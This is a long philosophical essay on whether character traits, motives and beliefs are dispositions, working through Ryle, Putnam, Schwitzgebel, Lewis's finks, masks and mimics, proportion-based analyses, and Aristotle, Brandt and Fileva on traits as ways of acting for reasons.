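On Ryle's analysis, "he boasted from vanity" means that the boast fits a general truth about what the man does whenever he has the chance. Elizabeth Anscombe objected in 1957 that someone can act from vanity once without being vain, and Alvarez (2015), in *Ryle on Motives and Dispositions*, develops the objection. For example, a modest man may boast from vanity once, at a school reunion, to impress someone who used to bully him, even though he doesn't generally behave this way.

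B. T. Wilkins defended Ryle in 1963 by pointing out that a law-like proposition about someone does not imply that he often acts vainly. Alvarez answers that this misses Anscombe's objection, which was that a man can act from vanity without having any general disposition to do so, even one he rarely exercises.

Alvarez argues that Ryle confused motives with character traits. If John joined the tennis club out of ambition, he joined in order to get ahead. Saying that he joined because he is ambitious adds that he tends to act for that sort of reason. Since she accepts Dependence, she thinks that traits depend on motives and not the other way round. On her account, a motive is a familiar pattern into which an observer fits someone's aim, belief and action. Revenge, for instance, is the pattern of harming someone because he has done harm, in the belief that the act will hurt him.

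Ryle's best reply draws on his remark, made in another context, that inference-tickets can be short-term. The man at the reunion may have had a disposition that lasted an hour. If the bully had looked bored by the man's salary, the man would have mentioned his house, and if the bully had left, the man would have stopped boasting. Such claims distinguish boasting out of vanity from boasting to win a bet, for example, and they go beyond what anyone saw him do.

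Alvarez could accept these claims and say that they follow from his aim that evening. But this reply preserves much of Ryle's view, because it allows an explanation by motive to concern what a person would do without implying anything about his character. It also shows why an observer must be careful when inferring traits from motives, since he could know that the cashier returned one overpayment out of honesty without knowing that she was an honest person.

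Alvarez adds that a mean person finds it easier to be mean than not, while a person who regularly overcomes a strong urge to run from danger is not a coward. Two soldiers might therefore hold their ground in all the same battles, although only one had to struggle against an urge to run. Ryle could include this struggle among the things a person would feel, but then he could not say that the difference between the soldiers can be seen from their outward conduct alone.

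### Beliefs that depend on desires

Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach both argued in 1957 that one cannot define a belief by what it disposes a person to do, because that depends on what the person wants. On Ryle's frozen pond, for example, a skater who thinks the ice is thin will keep to the edge if he wants to stay dry, but a stuntman with the same belief who has to fall through the ice for a film will head for the middle. If the stuntman thinks the ice will hold him, he will not bother to cross it.

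| | Wants to stay dry | Wants to fall through the ice |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the ice is thin | keeps to the edge | skates to the middle |
| Believes the ice will bear him | skates to the middle | keeps to the edge |

Both kinds of conduct appear in both rows, so neither reveals the belief by itself. Someone who wants to define the belief might add the desire as a condition:

*He believes the ice is thin if and only if he would keep to the edge, given that he wants to stay dry.*

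But he must then explain what it is to want to stay dry, and the obvious definition has the same form:

*He wants to stay dry if and only if he would keep to the edge, given that he believes the ice is thin.*

Each definition uses the word that the other is meant to explain. Adding more behaviour to the list does not remove the problem, because every new item brings in another desire. The skater will call his children away from the middle only if he wants them to stay dry too, and he will tell a stranger that the ice is thin only if he wants to be truthful.

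One response is to define beliefs and desires together. Neither x + y = 10 nor x − y = 4 determines x on its own, but together they determine that x is 7 and y is 3. Owens similarly holds that when people ascribe beliefs, desires and traits to someone, they describe his whole set of dispositions at once. This removes the circle but does not guarantee a unique answer, just as two equations can have more than one solution.

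A better reply on Ryle's behalf is that he never promised a definition free of mental words. His law about the vain man mentions what the man *thinks* will win admiration. Donald Davidson, whom Alvarez quotes, observed that Ryle's analysis depends on wants and beliefs. This circularity defeats any attempt to translate talk of minds into talk of movements, but it matters little when explaining "vain" to someone who already understands "thinks" and "admires".

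Ryle's account of vanity is hard to apply from conduct alone. To tell whether a remark was a boast, an observer must know what the speaker expected his listeners to admire, so he needs a view of the speaker's mind first.

### People who hide their pain

In *Brains and Behavior*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued against logical behaviourism by imagining a people called the super-Spartans. They feel pain as much as anyone does but can suppress every involuntary sign of it, according to the teaching notes *The Failure of Logical Behaviorism (Putnam)*. They do not hop about after stubbing a toe or snatch a hand back from a hot stove.

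Putnam then described the people of "X-world", who will not even admit to having pains and pretend not to know the word. In a passage reproduced in *Some objections to behaviorism*, one of them thinks that he will scream if the pain lasts another minute, then that he must not, because screaming would disgrace his family. Such people need not exist for the argument to work. If "he is in pain" simply meant that someone was disposed to behave in certain ways, the story would contradict itself, as a story about a married bachelor does, and Putnam thought it plainly did not.

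A behaviourist can answer that the man in X-world is disposed to scream, since he would scream if he stopped caring about his family's honour. That is probably true of him, but the answer refers to what he cares about, so it is again circular, explaining beliefs and desires in terms of other beliefs and desires. It also fails if he would keep suppressing his screams even after he stopped caring.

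Ryle has a better answer, because he distinguished lasting inclinations, such as vanity, from pangs and twinges, and he did not claim that a twinge was a disposition to wince. A better test of his account of vanity would be a super-Spartan who constantly daydreams about his own triumphs and hates his rivals' success but would never let any of it show. Ryle can call this man vain, because he includes daydreams and pangs among the things a vain person is prone to.

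But nobody could find this out by watching the man. If Ryle counts private daydreams, two people who would always act the same in public could still differ in vanity. His confidence that people can discover each other's motives then depends on the fact that few people hide so much for so long, not on what "vain" means.

### Schwitzgebel on feeling and thinking

Contemporary dispositionalists have accepted this consequence. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel says that a person believes something when he has the right pattern of dispositions to behave, think and have conscious experiences. A woman who believes there is bourbon in the cabinet will go there when she wants to make a Manhattan, and will feel disappointed if she finds only rye.

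Schwitzgebel calls such a pattern the stereotype for the belief. In 2002 he wrote that having a belief is nothing more than matching its stereotype to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum quote and then criticise this formulation in *Against dispositionalism* (2017). Since people can partly match a stereotype, they can partly believe something. One of Schwitzgebel's examples is a mother who says that her son does not smoke marijuana and criticises a friend whose child does, but feels suspicious when her son comes home late with red eyes and tells her therapist that she is worried. Schwitzgebel thinks that once someone has described everything she is disposed to do, feel and think, there is no further fact about whether she believes that he doesn't smoke it.

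Owens extends this approach to desires and character traits. On this view, an honest cashier and a frightened one differ in more than what they would do with the camera off. The honest cashier would presumably feel ashamed on finding she had kept a customer's money by mistake, whereas the frightened one would feel relieved that nobody had noticed. Their feelings could differ even if the camera never failed.

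### The case for stored beliefs

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum defend the main rival view, representationalism. On this view, believing something means having a mental representation of it, rather like a sentence, that plays a certain role in one's thinking. They hold that the mother has two contradictory beliefs, stored separately, and that different situations call up one or the other. Their account also allows for odd and divided behaviour, and they claim that it explains how such behaviour comes about.

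Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite experiments in support of this. In one, from 1956, people sorted a pack of cards. Those who had to make a pile of spades and clubs were much faster and made fewer mistakes than those who had to make a pile of cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts. Both piles contain the same cards, so a disposition to make one seems to be a disposition to make the other. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum attribute the delay to the form of the representation, since people take longer to apply a thought that contains "not".

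In another experiment, in 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had volunteers turn knobs, an extremely boring task, and then offered them either $1 or $20 to tell the next volunteers that it was fun. Those who received $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who received $20 did. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, whereas lying for almost nothing conflicted with the other volunteers' belief that they were good people. Those volunteers removed the conflict by coming to believe that the task had been fun. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that if beliefs obey surprising laws of this kind, there must be more to a belief than a pattern on the surface.

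A dispositionalist can accept both results. Metallurgists have discovered surprising facts about how steel becomes brittle and explain them by its internal structure, but brittleness is not the same thing as that structure, since glass is brittle too. Mental representations might likewise explain people's dispositions without being what belief consists in. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reject this compromise because they hold that if representations explain the central features of belief, an account of what belief is has to include them. The dispute is then partly about whether the best explanation of a thing always reveals what it is, which experiments with cards cannot settle.

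Some evidence is hard for representationalism to explain too. Owens describes a patient in whom surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. Researchers showed a snowy scene to the right half and a chicken's claw to the left, and the patient's left hand, which the right half controls, picked out a picture of a shovel. Asked why, he said that one uses a shovel to clean out a chicken coop. No single state seems to have guided both his hand and his speech, as a belief about what he had seen should have done. Owens worries that if beliefs have to be such states, psychologists could discover that nobody has any. A dispositionalist can just report what the patient would say and what his hand would do. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's separate stores of belief may also account for the patient, but they would then have to accept that everyday talk of what "he" believes is often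 inaccurate.

In his more recent essay, Schwitzgebel accuses representationalists of mistaking a cartoon sketch of the mind for its real structure. One of his objections is that they cannot specify which representations cause an action. When the woman goes to the cabinet, for example, she might be acting on a stored sentence about bourbon, about whiskey, or about where she left the bottle. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum had already argued that such questions have empirical answers. If someone has stored the belief that there are eight planets, she should confirm it faster than she confirms that there are fewer than 127, which she would have to infer. This is a reasonable test of whether a belief is stored, although, as they acknowledge, retrieval can sometimes be slower than inference.

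Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's most general objection is that a disposition to act produces no action until some mental event triggers it, just as a fragile glass does not break until something hits it. Ryle would have agreed that an action needs a trigger, though he thought it was usually something public, such as a neighbour looking around for the salt. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum add that if something underlying the disposition causes the action, it must be either neural or psychological. They think no kind of brain state corresponds neatly to a given belief, so they conclude that the cause must be mental representations.

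They are much closer to Ryle on character. In their example, knowing that Barack Obama is conscientious helps people to understand why he has no credit-card debt and to predict that he will not leave dirty dishes in the sink, even though his conscientiousness is not an object inside him that acts on his other mental states. Helping people to explain and predict in this way is what an inference-ticket is for. But they suggest that a fuller theory might trace such traits to mental structures that do cause behaviour. If it did, someone who could examine those structures in the cashier might learn whether she was honest without switching off the camera.

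## Dispositions as properties that cause behaviour

Realists about dispositions hold that a glass is fragile because of a property it has now, and that this property will help to cause the breaking if somebody drops the glass. David Armstrong identified the glass's fragility with that property, while David Lewis claimed only that a fragile glass must have such a property. On either view, an honest cashier has some property that would help to cause her to return an overpayment, and she has it even on days when nobody overpays her. Ryle took "honest" to concern only what she would do. Realists reply with cases in which a thing has a disposition but would not show it, or lacks the disposition but would still give the typical response.

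### Finks

The target of these cases is the simple conditional analysis. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, adds a time to the formula, with C again for the stimulus condition and M for the manifestation:

*x is disposed at time t to M in C if and only if x would M if C came about at t.*

The time matters because things can gain or lose dispositions. Glass-blowers make a new joint less fragile by annealing it, and peace and quiet can soothe an irascible man. The analysis fails when the stimulus itself causes such a change.

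The philosopher C. B. Martin gave a counterexample to the conditional analysis of dispositions with a device he called an electro-fink. A live wire is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. On the conditional analysis, a wire is live if and only if current would flow on contact. The electro-fink is connected to a dead wire, detects any approaching conductor and makes the wire live before contact. The analysis therefore implies that the wire is already live, though it is dead. The device can also run in reverse, making a live wire dead whenever a conductor approaches, so the analysis implies that the wire is dead, though it is live. Philosophers call a disposition finkish if the test for it would remove it, and call its absence a finkish lack if the test would supply it.

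A timid man is like the dead wire if his brother is ready to give him enough brandy to make him bold as soon as anyone threatens him. He would stand his ground if a bully picked a quarrel with him, but he is not brave before he drinks the brandy. An irascible man is like the live wire on the reverse cycle if his wife puts on a favourite record at the first insult and the music soothes him before he loses his temper. He stops being irascible when someone provokes him.

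Lewis argues that a disposition can briefly outlast the arrival of its stimulus without producing its response, because many dispositions take time to act. Charge builds up, small cracks spread, vexation accumulates, and a fink can interrupt the process halfway. Many quarrels develop slowly enough for even a slow fink like brandy to interrupt them. The disposition therefore need not vanish at the instant the stimulus arrives, which would require a strange kind of instantaneous causation. An ordinary circuit-breaker is a fink in this sense, if the response in question is a current that lasts long enough to electrocute someone.

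A defender of the analysis may still say that the protected thing was never fragile, because it also had a second disposition to lose its fragility. Lewis replies with the example of a sorcerer who is fond of one glass. The sorcerer has done nothing to the glass, but he has resolved to cast a spell that will toughen it if anything strikes it, so it would survive a blow. Yet the glass is an exact copy of unprotected glasses from the same production line, which are fragile, and the only protective disposition belongs to the sorcerer.

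This reply depends on the assumption that dispositions are intrinsic, meaning that two exact copies under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions, whatever their surroundings. There are exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sydney Shoemaker's example of a key that loses its disposition to open his front door when someone changes the lock, and Jennifer McKitrick's examples of vulnerability and visibility. But the assumption seems right for character. Moving to a dangerous street makes a woman more vulnerable without changing anything intrinsic to her, but it does not make her more or less honest.

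### Masks and mimics

Unlike the sorcerer's glass, a glass in thick packing does not change when something strikes the box, because the packing absorbs the shock. In 1992, Mark Johnston discussed such cases and said that the packing masks the glass's fragility. In 1998, Alexander Bird called things like the packing "antidotes".

Circumstances often mask people's traits. A talkative woman who travels alone in a country whose language she does not speak may hardly speak for a fortnight. She is still talkative, and on the flight home she will talk freely to a passenger who shares her language.

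A mimic produces the typical response where the disposition is absent. Lewis's example, which he credits more or less to Daniel Nolan, is the Hater of Styrofoam. A styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and whenever the Hater hears that sound, he comes and tears the dish apart. If the Hater were within earshot, a struck dish would end up broken, but it seems wrong to call it fragile.

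A miser's wife might act as a mimic by making him seem generous. Whenever he opens a letter from a charity, he groans at the thought of parting with money, and his wife, who recognises the groan, sends a cheque in his name. The charity would get money if it wrote to him, and it has good reason to think him generous. His meanness is even one of the causes of the gift, because without it he would not have groaned.

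### Lewis's reformed analysis

Martin concluded that dispositions cannot be explained in terms of anything else. Lewis thought this an overreaction and tried to repair the conditional by adding the disposition's causal basis. He accepted from Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson that every disposition has such a basis. The simplest form of their argument starts from the assumption that the world is deterministic, so that earlier conditions settle whether a glass would break when knocked. If the glass is fragile, it would break, so something about it must combine with the knock to cause it to break. Lewis noticed that this argument relies on the simple analysis he had just rejected, but he thought the analysis was still true of most fragile things most of the time.

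His own analysis, slightly reworded, is:

*x is disposed at t to M in C if and only if x has at t some intrinsic property B such that, for some later time t′, if C came about at t and x kept B until t′, then C and x's having B would together be an x-complete cause of x's doing M.*

The dead wire does not count as live, and the timid man does not count as brave before he drinks, because x must already have B at t and neither of them yet has the property that would cause the behaviour.

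B must also be intrinsic, as the example of Willie shows. Willie is weak and peaceable, but he has a very large brother who is neither. Anyone who bothers Willie will regret it, so in a sense he is dangerous to cross. But a property of his brother causes the regret, and Lewis wants to ascribe the disposition to the brother rather than to Willie.

Supposing that x keeps B until t′ solves the cases of the live wire and the sorcerer's glass. If the glass kept its brittle structure long enough after the blow, the structure and the blow would together break it. Lewis argues that we can suppose this even though the glass would in fact lose that structure, which may make the supposition seem like cheating. His reason is that people can reason sensibly about one supposition inside another. For example, it can be true that if Anna came to the party she would not bring her brother, and also that if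 she came and brought him, they would quarrel.

Lewis requires B to be a cause because otherwise any irrelevant property would qualify. If the dead wire is red, then it would conduct if a conductor touched it and it stayed red, but its redness doesn't help cause it to conduct. An x-complete cause includes every property of x that contributes to the effect, though it may omit outside events. Suppose the timid man already resents bullies, and standing up to one takes both resentment and nerve. His resentment would be one cause of his standing his ground, but not an x-complete one, because it leaves out his nerve, which the brandy must still supply.

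Lewis's formula holds fixed only one intrinsic property of the glass. Holding them all fixed would make the formula shorter, but Lewis points out that a glass that did not change intrinsically would not bend, vibrate or crack when struck, and so would not break.

On the reformed analysis, a thing can be disposed to do something and also disposed not to do it, which Lewis calls surprising but harmless. Take a magistrate who cares about justice but would stop caring if he saw a large bribe. He would refuse the bribe if his concern for justice survived the offer, so he is finkishly disposed to refuse bribes. He is also disposed to take them, because of whatever in him would make him stop caring. This may be harmless for glass, but for the magistrate it leaves open which disposition matters when we ask whether he is honest. Most people would presumably say the disposition to take bribes.

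### Lewis's replies on masks and mimics

The reformed analysis still fails for the packed glass and the styrofoam dish. The glass keeps its brittle structure throughout the blow and does not break, so the analysis implies that it is not disposed to break. The dish also keeps its structure, and that structure makes the sound that brings the Hater, so the analysis implies that the dish is disposed to break. Schlosser, in *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, cites a blunter example from Toby Handfield and Bird, in which an iron cooking pot is attached to a grenade with a detonator so sensitive that any knock would blow the pot to pieces.

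Lewis thought that cases like that of a poison taken with its antidote concern the meaning of particular words, not the nature of dispositions in general. If antidotes are a problem for defining a poison as something disposed to kill whoever swallows it, the definition should add "without its antidote". He suspected that adding this and saying that the antidote masks the poison's disposition were just two ways of describing the same facts.

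His reply about mimics is that "fragile" implies breaking by a certain direct and standard process, which does not include being broken by an angry man with strong hands. Some words carry no such restriction. People call HIV a lethal virus even though it kills mainly by weakening the body's defences against other infections. Words for people seem to vary in the same way. A man may be accident-prone however his accidents come about, but a gift shows generosity only if it comes about in a particular way, so the miser's cheques do not show that he is generous.

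The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds a tension in Lewis's position. Lewis argued that the sorcerer's glass is fragile because exact copies of it are fragile. A packed glass also has exact copies, sitting unpacked on a shelf, that are certainly disposed to break when struck. If the packed glass is not, the disposition depends on the surroundings after all. Lewis can say that both glasses are disposed to break when struck *without packing*, but then it is unclear why a defender of the simple analysis cannot say something similar about the sorcerer.

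### In defence of the simple analysis

Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen have defended the simple analysis in roughly this way. They hold that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, but is disposed to break when struck in the absence of packing. The first matching conditional is false and the second is true, as the analysis requires. Choi similarly holds that, while the Hater is about, the styrofoam dish really is disposed to break when struck, but not to break when struck in his absence. On this approach, the talkative woman abroad is disposed to chat to people who can understand her, but not to whoever is near her.

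The approach has the advantage of treating finks, masks and mimics alike, whereas Lewis needs a different device for each. It also does not rely on causal bases, so a follower of Ryle could accept it.

It is hard to define "fragile" in a way that excludes all interference. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* argues that nobody has a complete list of the things that can interfere, and that the obvious summary, "whatever stops fragile things from breaking", is circular because it uses the word "fragile". It argues that Gundersen's appeal to standard conditions is no better, since he does not specify them. Martin had earlier objected, similarly, that adding "other things being equal" threatens to reduce the analysis to the claim that a glass would break unless it didn't.

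According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Choi answers that the relevant conditions are those that people who have the concept regard as ordinary. These people include nearly everyone in the case of fragility, but only a small number of physicists in the case of superconductivity. If packing glasses were so common that it counted as ordinary, Choi would say that packed glasses were not fragile.

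This is tolerable for glass but much harder to accept for honesty. In a town where cameras had watched every till for generations, people would regard being watched as an ordinary part of handling money. A cashier who returned overpayments only because of the camera would then be disposed to return them under ordinary conditions. Most people would still want to know what she would do without the camera, even if one was almost always there.

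### Proportions of cases

Another approach stops looking for a single decisive condition. Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, argue that analyses that avoid finks and masks still face other problems, including Achilles' heels and comparisons. A sturdy concrete block that would shatter only if it landed on one corner at exactly the right angle and force is not fragile, even though those conditions might be normal for a falling object. Conversely, a crystal glass that would survive one particular kind of fall is still fragile. One glass can also be more fragile than another, whereas a conditional is simply true or false.

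Manley and Wasserman therefore propose:

*x is disposed to M in C if and only if x would M in some suitable proportion of C-cases.*

A C-case is a specific way in which the stimulus condition could occur, such as a fall from one metre onto a floor of a certain hardness. The concrete block would break in very few such cases and the crystal glass in nearly all, so only the glass is fragile. The glass would survive in cases where packing or a sorcerer protects it, but there are plenty of cases without either. The suitable proportion depends on the disposition and on the context of the conversation. The more fragile of two glasses is the one that would break in more cases.

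Under this proposal, a person's observed record can be far from the facts that matter. Suppose that 1,000 equally weighted cases represent all the ways a customer might overpay, and that two cashiers, Ruth and Joan, would behave as follows.

| Kind of case | Number of cases | Ruth would return the money | Joan would return the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera on | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Camera off, small sum | 500 | 490 | 100 |
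| Camera off, large sum | 300 | 240 | 10 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 930 | 310 |

If honesty requires returning the money in at least 80 per cent of cases, Ruth, at 93 per cent, is honest and Joan, at 31 per cent, is not. But if each has been overpaid forty times, always with the camera on, their records are identical.

A few cases drawn at random from the whole thousand would be far better evidence. The chance of returning the money in four such cases is about 0.93^4, or 75 per cent, for Ruth and about 0.31^4, or just under 1 per cent, for Joan. Four returns in a random sample would thus favour the hypothesis that the cashier behaves like Ruth by about 80 to 1. But nobody can draw such a sample, because most of the cases never happen.

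The result also depends on how the cases are weighted. If 960 of the thousand had the camera on, as in most modern shops, and the rates within each kind stayed the same, Joan would return the money in about 97 per cent of all the cases and would pass the test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the proposal has no agreed way to weight cases or to compare the sizes of two infinite sets. Someone who gives unwatched cases a large weight has presumably already decided that honesty is about what people do when unwatched, which seems correct but doesn't follow from the proportions.

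Chance raises a further difficulty. Suppose that in each specific case a glass has a 99 per cent chance of breaking. Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, objects that there may then be no case in which the glass *would* break, because in every case it might not, and so the glass would not count as fragile. She proposes dividing the cases so finely that each is a complete possible course of events, in which the glass either breaks or doesn't, and then counting those in which it breaks. An honest person who gives in to temptation one time in a hundred, with no difference in the circumstances, would then still count as honest.

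Vetter later dropped the stimulus condition and counted the cases in which a thing shows the manifestation, whatever sets it off. This suits some traits well, such as talkativeness, because a talkative man may need no prompting and it would be hard to say what the stimulus for his talking is.

### Masks inside the agent

The packing, the sorcerer and the Hater all interfere with an object from outside. In people, the most interesting interference comes from inside. Fear might stop a greedy man from stealing, or shyness might stop a kind man from offering help.

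Lauren Ashwell's example of an internal mask is a poisonous berry with an indigestible skin. Anyone who swallows the berry whole is unharmed because of the skin, which is part of the berry, yet it seems natural to call the berry poisonous. Randolph Clarke also defends the possibility of such interference from within the object. Choi and Handfield deny that dispositions can be interfered with in this way. Choi grants that a triangle that would turn itself into a rectangle if anyone began to count its corners is still a triangle until then. But he thinks a glass is not fragile if its own nature would make it lose its brittle structure when struck.

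Turyn, in *On dispositional masks*, discusses Choi's alternative explanation of some apparent internal masks. If a footballer drops the ball on his way to score, Choi would say that he only ever had a certain chance of scoring, and that nothing masked his ability, just as nothing prevents a fair coin that lands on heads from landing on tails. Turyn accepts this explanation for the footballer but not for drunkenness, because drunkenness is a state of the person that interferes with what he can otherwise do. If a surgeon is careful when sober, her clumsiness after a bottle of wine does not seem to show that she was careless all along.

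Temporary states like drunkenness are easier cases because an observer can wait for them to pass. A harder case is a man who badly wants other people's money but believes that God sees and punishes every theft. Unlike the cashier's fear of the camera, his fear applies everywhere, so no change in his surroundings would lead him to steal. On the proportion account, he therefore counts as reliably honest in his dealings if the cases vary only in their surroundings. For Clarke or Ashwell, he could be disposed to steal and have a fear that masks the disposition.

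On Lewis's analysis, whether the man is disposed to steal depends on how his fear works. If temptation made him afraid and the fear removed his greed, he would be finkishly disposed to steal, since he would steal if the greed lasted. If the greed lasted and the fear only stopped him from acting on it, he would not be disposed to steal. This seems the wrong way round, because the man who still wants the money is surely closer to being a thief.

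Part of the dispute may be about which disposition we have in mind. The man is not disposed to take money, given everything he believes, but he is disposed to want it, to envy people who have it, and perhaps to take it if he lost his faith. That last disposition would show after a change in him rather than in his surroundings, and an observer would need some reason to treat his faith as a mask rather than as part of his character. An observer can easily separate the berry from its mask by peeling it.

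### Whether the disposition does the causing

Even if every trait has a causal basis, the trait itself may not cause anything. On Armstrong's view, which gives the simplest answer, the cashier's honesty is the brain state that leads her to return the money, so her honesty causes the returns. But some fragile things have irregular arrangements of atoms, and others have weak bonds between molecules. Fragility can't be identical with both structures, because they would then be identical with each other. Two honest people may likewise differ in what makes them honest, and on Armstrong's view "honesty" would then refer to a different property in each.

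Prior, Pargetter and Jackson therefore took a disposition to be a second-order property, the property of having some basis or other that would cause the behaviour. All fragile things can share that property. But the basis and the blow are together enough to break the glass, so the second-order property contributes nothing to the breaking. They concluded that dispositions cause nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this with the doctor in Molière who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

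Jonathan Schaffer replied that an effect often has more causes than it needs. When a large round rock breaks a window, either half of the rock would have been enough, and it would be odd to conclude that neither half did anything. The comparison is not exact, because a disposition is not separate from its basis in the way that one half of a rock is separate from the other. Lewis, who leaned towards Prior's view, suggested instead that the glass's having its structure and its having some basis for breaking are a single event, which causes the breaking under either description. He admitted that this was "complicated and contentious" and designed his analysis not to depend on it.

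The dispute makes little difference to what an observer should look for. On all these views, "she returned it because she was honest" is true only if something of the right kind in her helped cause the return. It is false if the return happened because a colleague corrected the till behind her back.

### The evidence of a single response

If finks, masks and mimics are possible, then neither a response nor its absence proves whether an agent has the disposition. The charity was wrong about the miser, and the other passengers on a foreign bus would be wrong about the talkative woman. How likely an observer is to be wrong depends on how common such interference is.

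A single action can be useful but inconclusive evidence of a disposition. Suppose something stops an honest person from returning an overpayment in one case out of five, and something leads a dishonest person to return it in one case out of ten. An observer who starts with even odds that a cashier is honest should be about 89 per cent confident of it after seeing her return the money, and about 18 per cent confident after seeing her keep it.

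An observer also cannot always tell from what happened whether interference was present. Turyn points out that bubble wrap masks a glass's fragility even if nobody ever drops the glass, and that a mask may only lower the chance of breaking, say from 100 per cent to 10. A masked glass can therefore still break.

A person who has a trait can also give the expected response because of something other than the trait. Lewis describes a glass that, when struck, would lose one basis for its fragility and immediately gain another. It would break, but not because of the fragility it had before. Similarly, a cashier might be honest while the shop is empty, but lose her concern for customers and become afraid when she sees a camera as they pay. She would return every overpayment out of fear, so none of the returns would show her honesty.

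A chemist could settle such doubts about glass by examining its structure, but nobody yet knows what to look for in an honest person's brain. The observer must therefore work out from the cashier's behaviour what caused her to return the money each time, which presumably means finding out what she took to be a reason for returning it.

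## Traits as ways of acting for reasons

Some philosophers think that traits such as honesty differ in kind from fragility, because people show these traits in intentional actions. A glass has no reason for breaking when it hits the floor, but a cashier who hands back an overpayment normally has a reason, and whether she acted honestly seems to depend on what it was. On this view, calling the cashier honest is a claim about the sort of reason that moves her.

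### Aristotle on character and choice

Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* defines virtue as "a state of character concerned with choice" that lies in a mean between two vices. Generosity, for example, lies between wastefulness and meanness. The mean varies from person to person. Even if ten pounds of food is too much and two too little, six may be too little for the wrestler Milo and too much for a beginning athlete. Someone with practical wisdom finds the right amount by reasoning about the particular case.

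An observer cannot tell how generous someone is from the size of their gifts. Aristotle remarks that anyone can give or spend money, but few people do so to the right person, to the right extent, at the right time and with the right motive. A bank statement shows the recipient, sum and date, but not the motive.

According to Aristotle, an act is just if a just man would do it, but the man who does it is just only if he also does it as just men do. In Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he adds that justice makes people wish for what is just as well as do it. A man who gives a tenth of his income to the poor because he thinks he ought to, but resents every payment, fails this test. He makes the same gifts a generous man would, but he would be glad of an excuse to stop.

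A sense of duty does not by itself rule out generosity. *Against Reductivist Character Realism* gives the example of Mother Teresa, who believed that God had commanded her to care for the poor and so saw this work as no more than her duty. She still seems generous. Presumably she differs from a grudging donor in caring about the people she helped, and a list of what each of them gave would not show that difference.

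Choice also requires that the act come from the agent. Aristotle calls an act compulsory when its source lies outside the person and he contributes nothing, as when a wind carries him somewhere. A sailor who throws cargo overboard in a storm is a mixed case. Nobody would do this for its own sake, but the sailor chooses it at the time to save the ship. An onlooker who did not know about the storm might think him wasteful.

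### Brandt's lasting desires

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed in 1970 that traits are lasting desires and aversions, which lead to action when they combine with beliefs about how to get what one wants. A thirsty man's desire for water is not part of his character, because it does not last. In *Two Senses of “Why”* (2016), Iskra Fileva rejects Brandt's theory but argues that it improves on Ryle's.

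One of Fileva's examples is a man who gives his supervisor a birthday card. He may be kind or obsequious, and the card could be the same in either case. Fileva holds that the right description depends on the kind of reason he had, such as wanting to cheer the supervisor up or wanting a promotion. If traits were just tendencies to do things like giving cards, a kind man and an obsequious man who both gave cards would have the same trait. Brandt can distinguish them by what they want.

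A follower of Ryle can reply that the two men would behave differently on other occasions, since only the kind man would give a card to the cleaner too. This reply works better for some motives than for others. Aristotle distinguished the flatterer, who pleases people for his own advantage, from the obsequious man, who has no such aim. The flatterer would ignore the cleaner, but the obsequious man would give her a card. He might behave differently from the kind man only when kindness meant displeasing someone, for example by telling the supervisor that her plan contained a mistake.

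Fileva raises the same objection to Ryle's account of vanity. A man who does whatever he thinks will win admiration and envy may be vain, but he may instead be trying to escape a crippling sense of worthlessness. Her objection succeeds against the single law-like proposition she quotes from Ryle, but it is less effective against his whole account. On that account, a vain man also daydreams about his successes and avoids remembering his failures, whereas a man who feels worthless probably remembers his failures vividly.

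Fileva describes a secret racist who never says or does anything racist. She thinks Ryle would have to deny that such a person could exist, whereas Brandt can say the man has a lasting aversion to people of another race. But Ryle can say the man would behave differently if, for example, he no longer feared losing his job. If he would keep his secret whatever happened, he is like the super-Spartan who never lets his vanity show, and Ryle can again point to his private thoughts and feelings.

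Fileva thinks that motives are sometimes not enough for a trait. In her later paper, *Can Character Traits Be Based on Brute Psychological Facts?*, she denies that a woman is kind if she feels kindly but never shows it because she wants to seem tough. In the earlier paper she allows that a monk who lives in seclusion might be disposed to kindness and never do anything kind. The two judgements are consistent if what matters is that the woman had opportunities to act kindly and the monk had none. Alvarez, who thinks a trait must have shown itself in some way, would still want evidence of the monk's kindness in his thoughts or feelings.

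### Compulsions and phobias

Fileva's main objection to Brandt is that some lasting desires are not part of a person's character. A woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder washes her hands twenty times a day. A purely behavioural account would count her as very cleanly, and so would Brandt's theory, because her desire to wash is strong and has lasted for years. Fileva thinks it is wrong to say that she washes because she is "cleanly", since a compulsion drives her, whereas a cleanly person washes for reasons. Similarly, if a sleepwalker went through his wife's files, we would not call him curious.

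Brandt could answer that the woman may want relief from a feeling of dread, while the cleanly person wants clean hands. If so, a laboratory test showing no germs on their hands would satisfy the cleanly person but not the woman. This reply is reasonable in some cases, but other people with the disorder may really want to be clean, and far more than anyone has reason to.

It is also doubtful that the woman has no reason for what she does. She goes to the sink to wash and could say so if asked, so in the ordinary sense she acts intentionally. Fileva needs a stricter sense of acting for a reason, and she bases it on values. Values affect which reasons a person notices and which she acts on. Fileva thinks a rational person can care more or less about hygiene, but not so much that she would keep interrupting a family dinner to wash her hands. But it is hard to draw the line there, because a workaholic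 may leave the table just as often to answer messages, and Fileva uses "workaholic" as an example of a trait.

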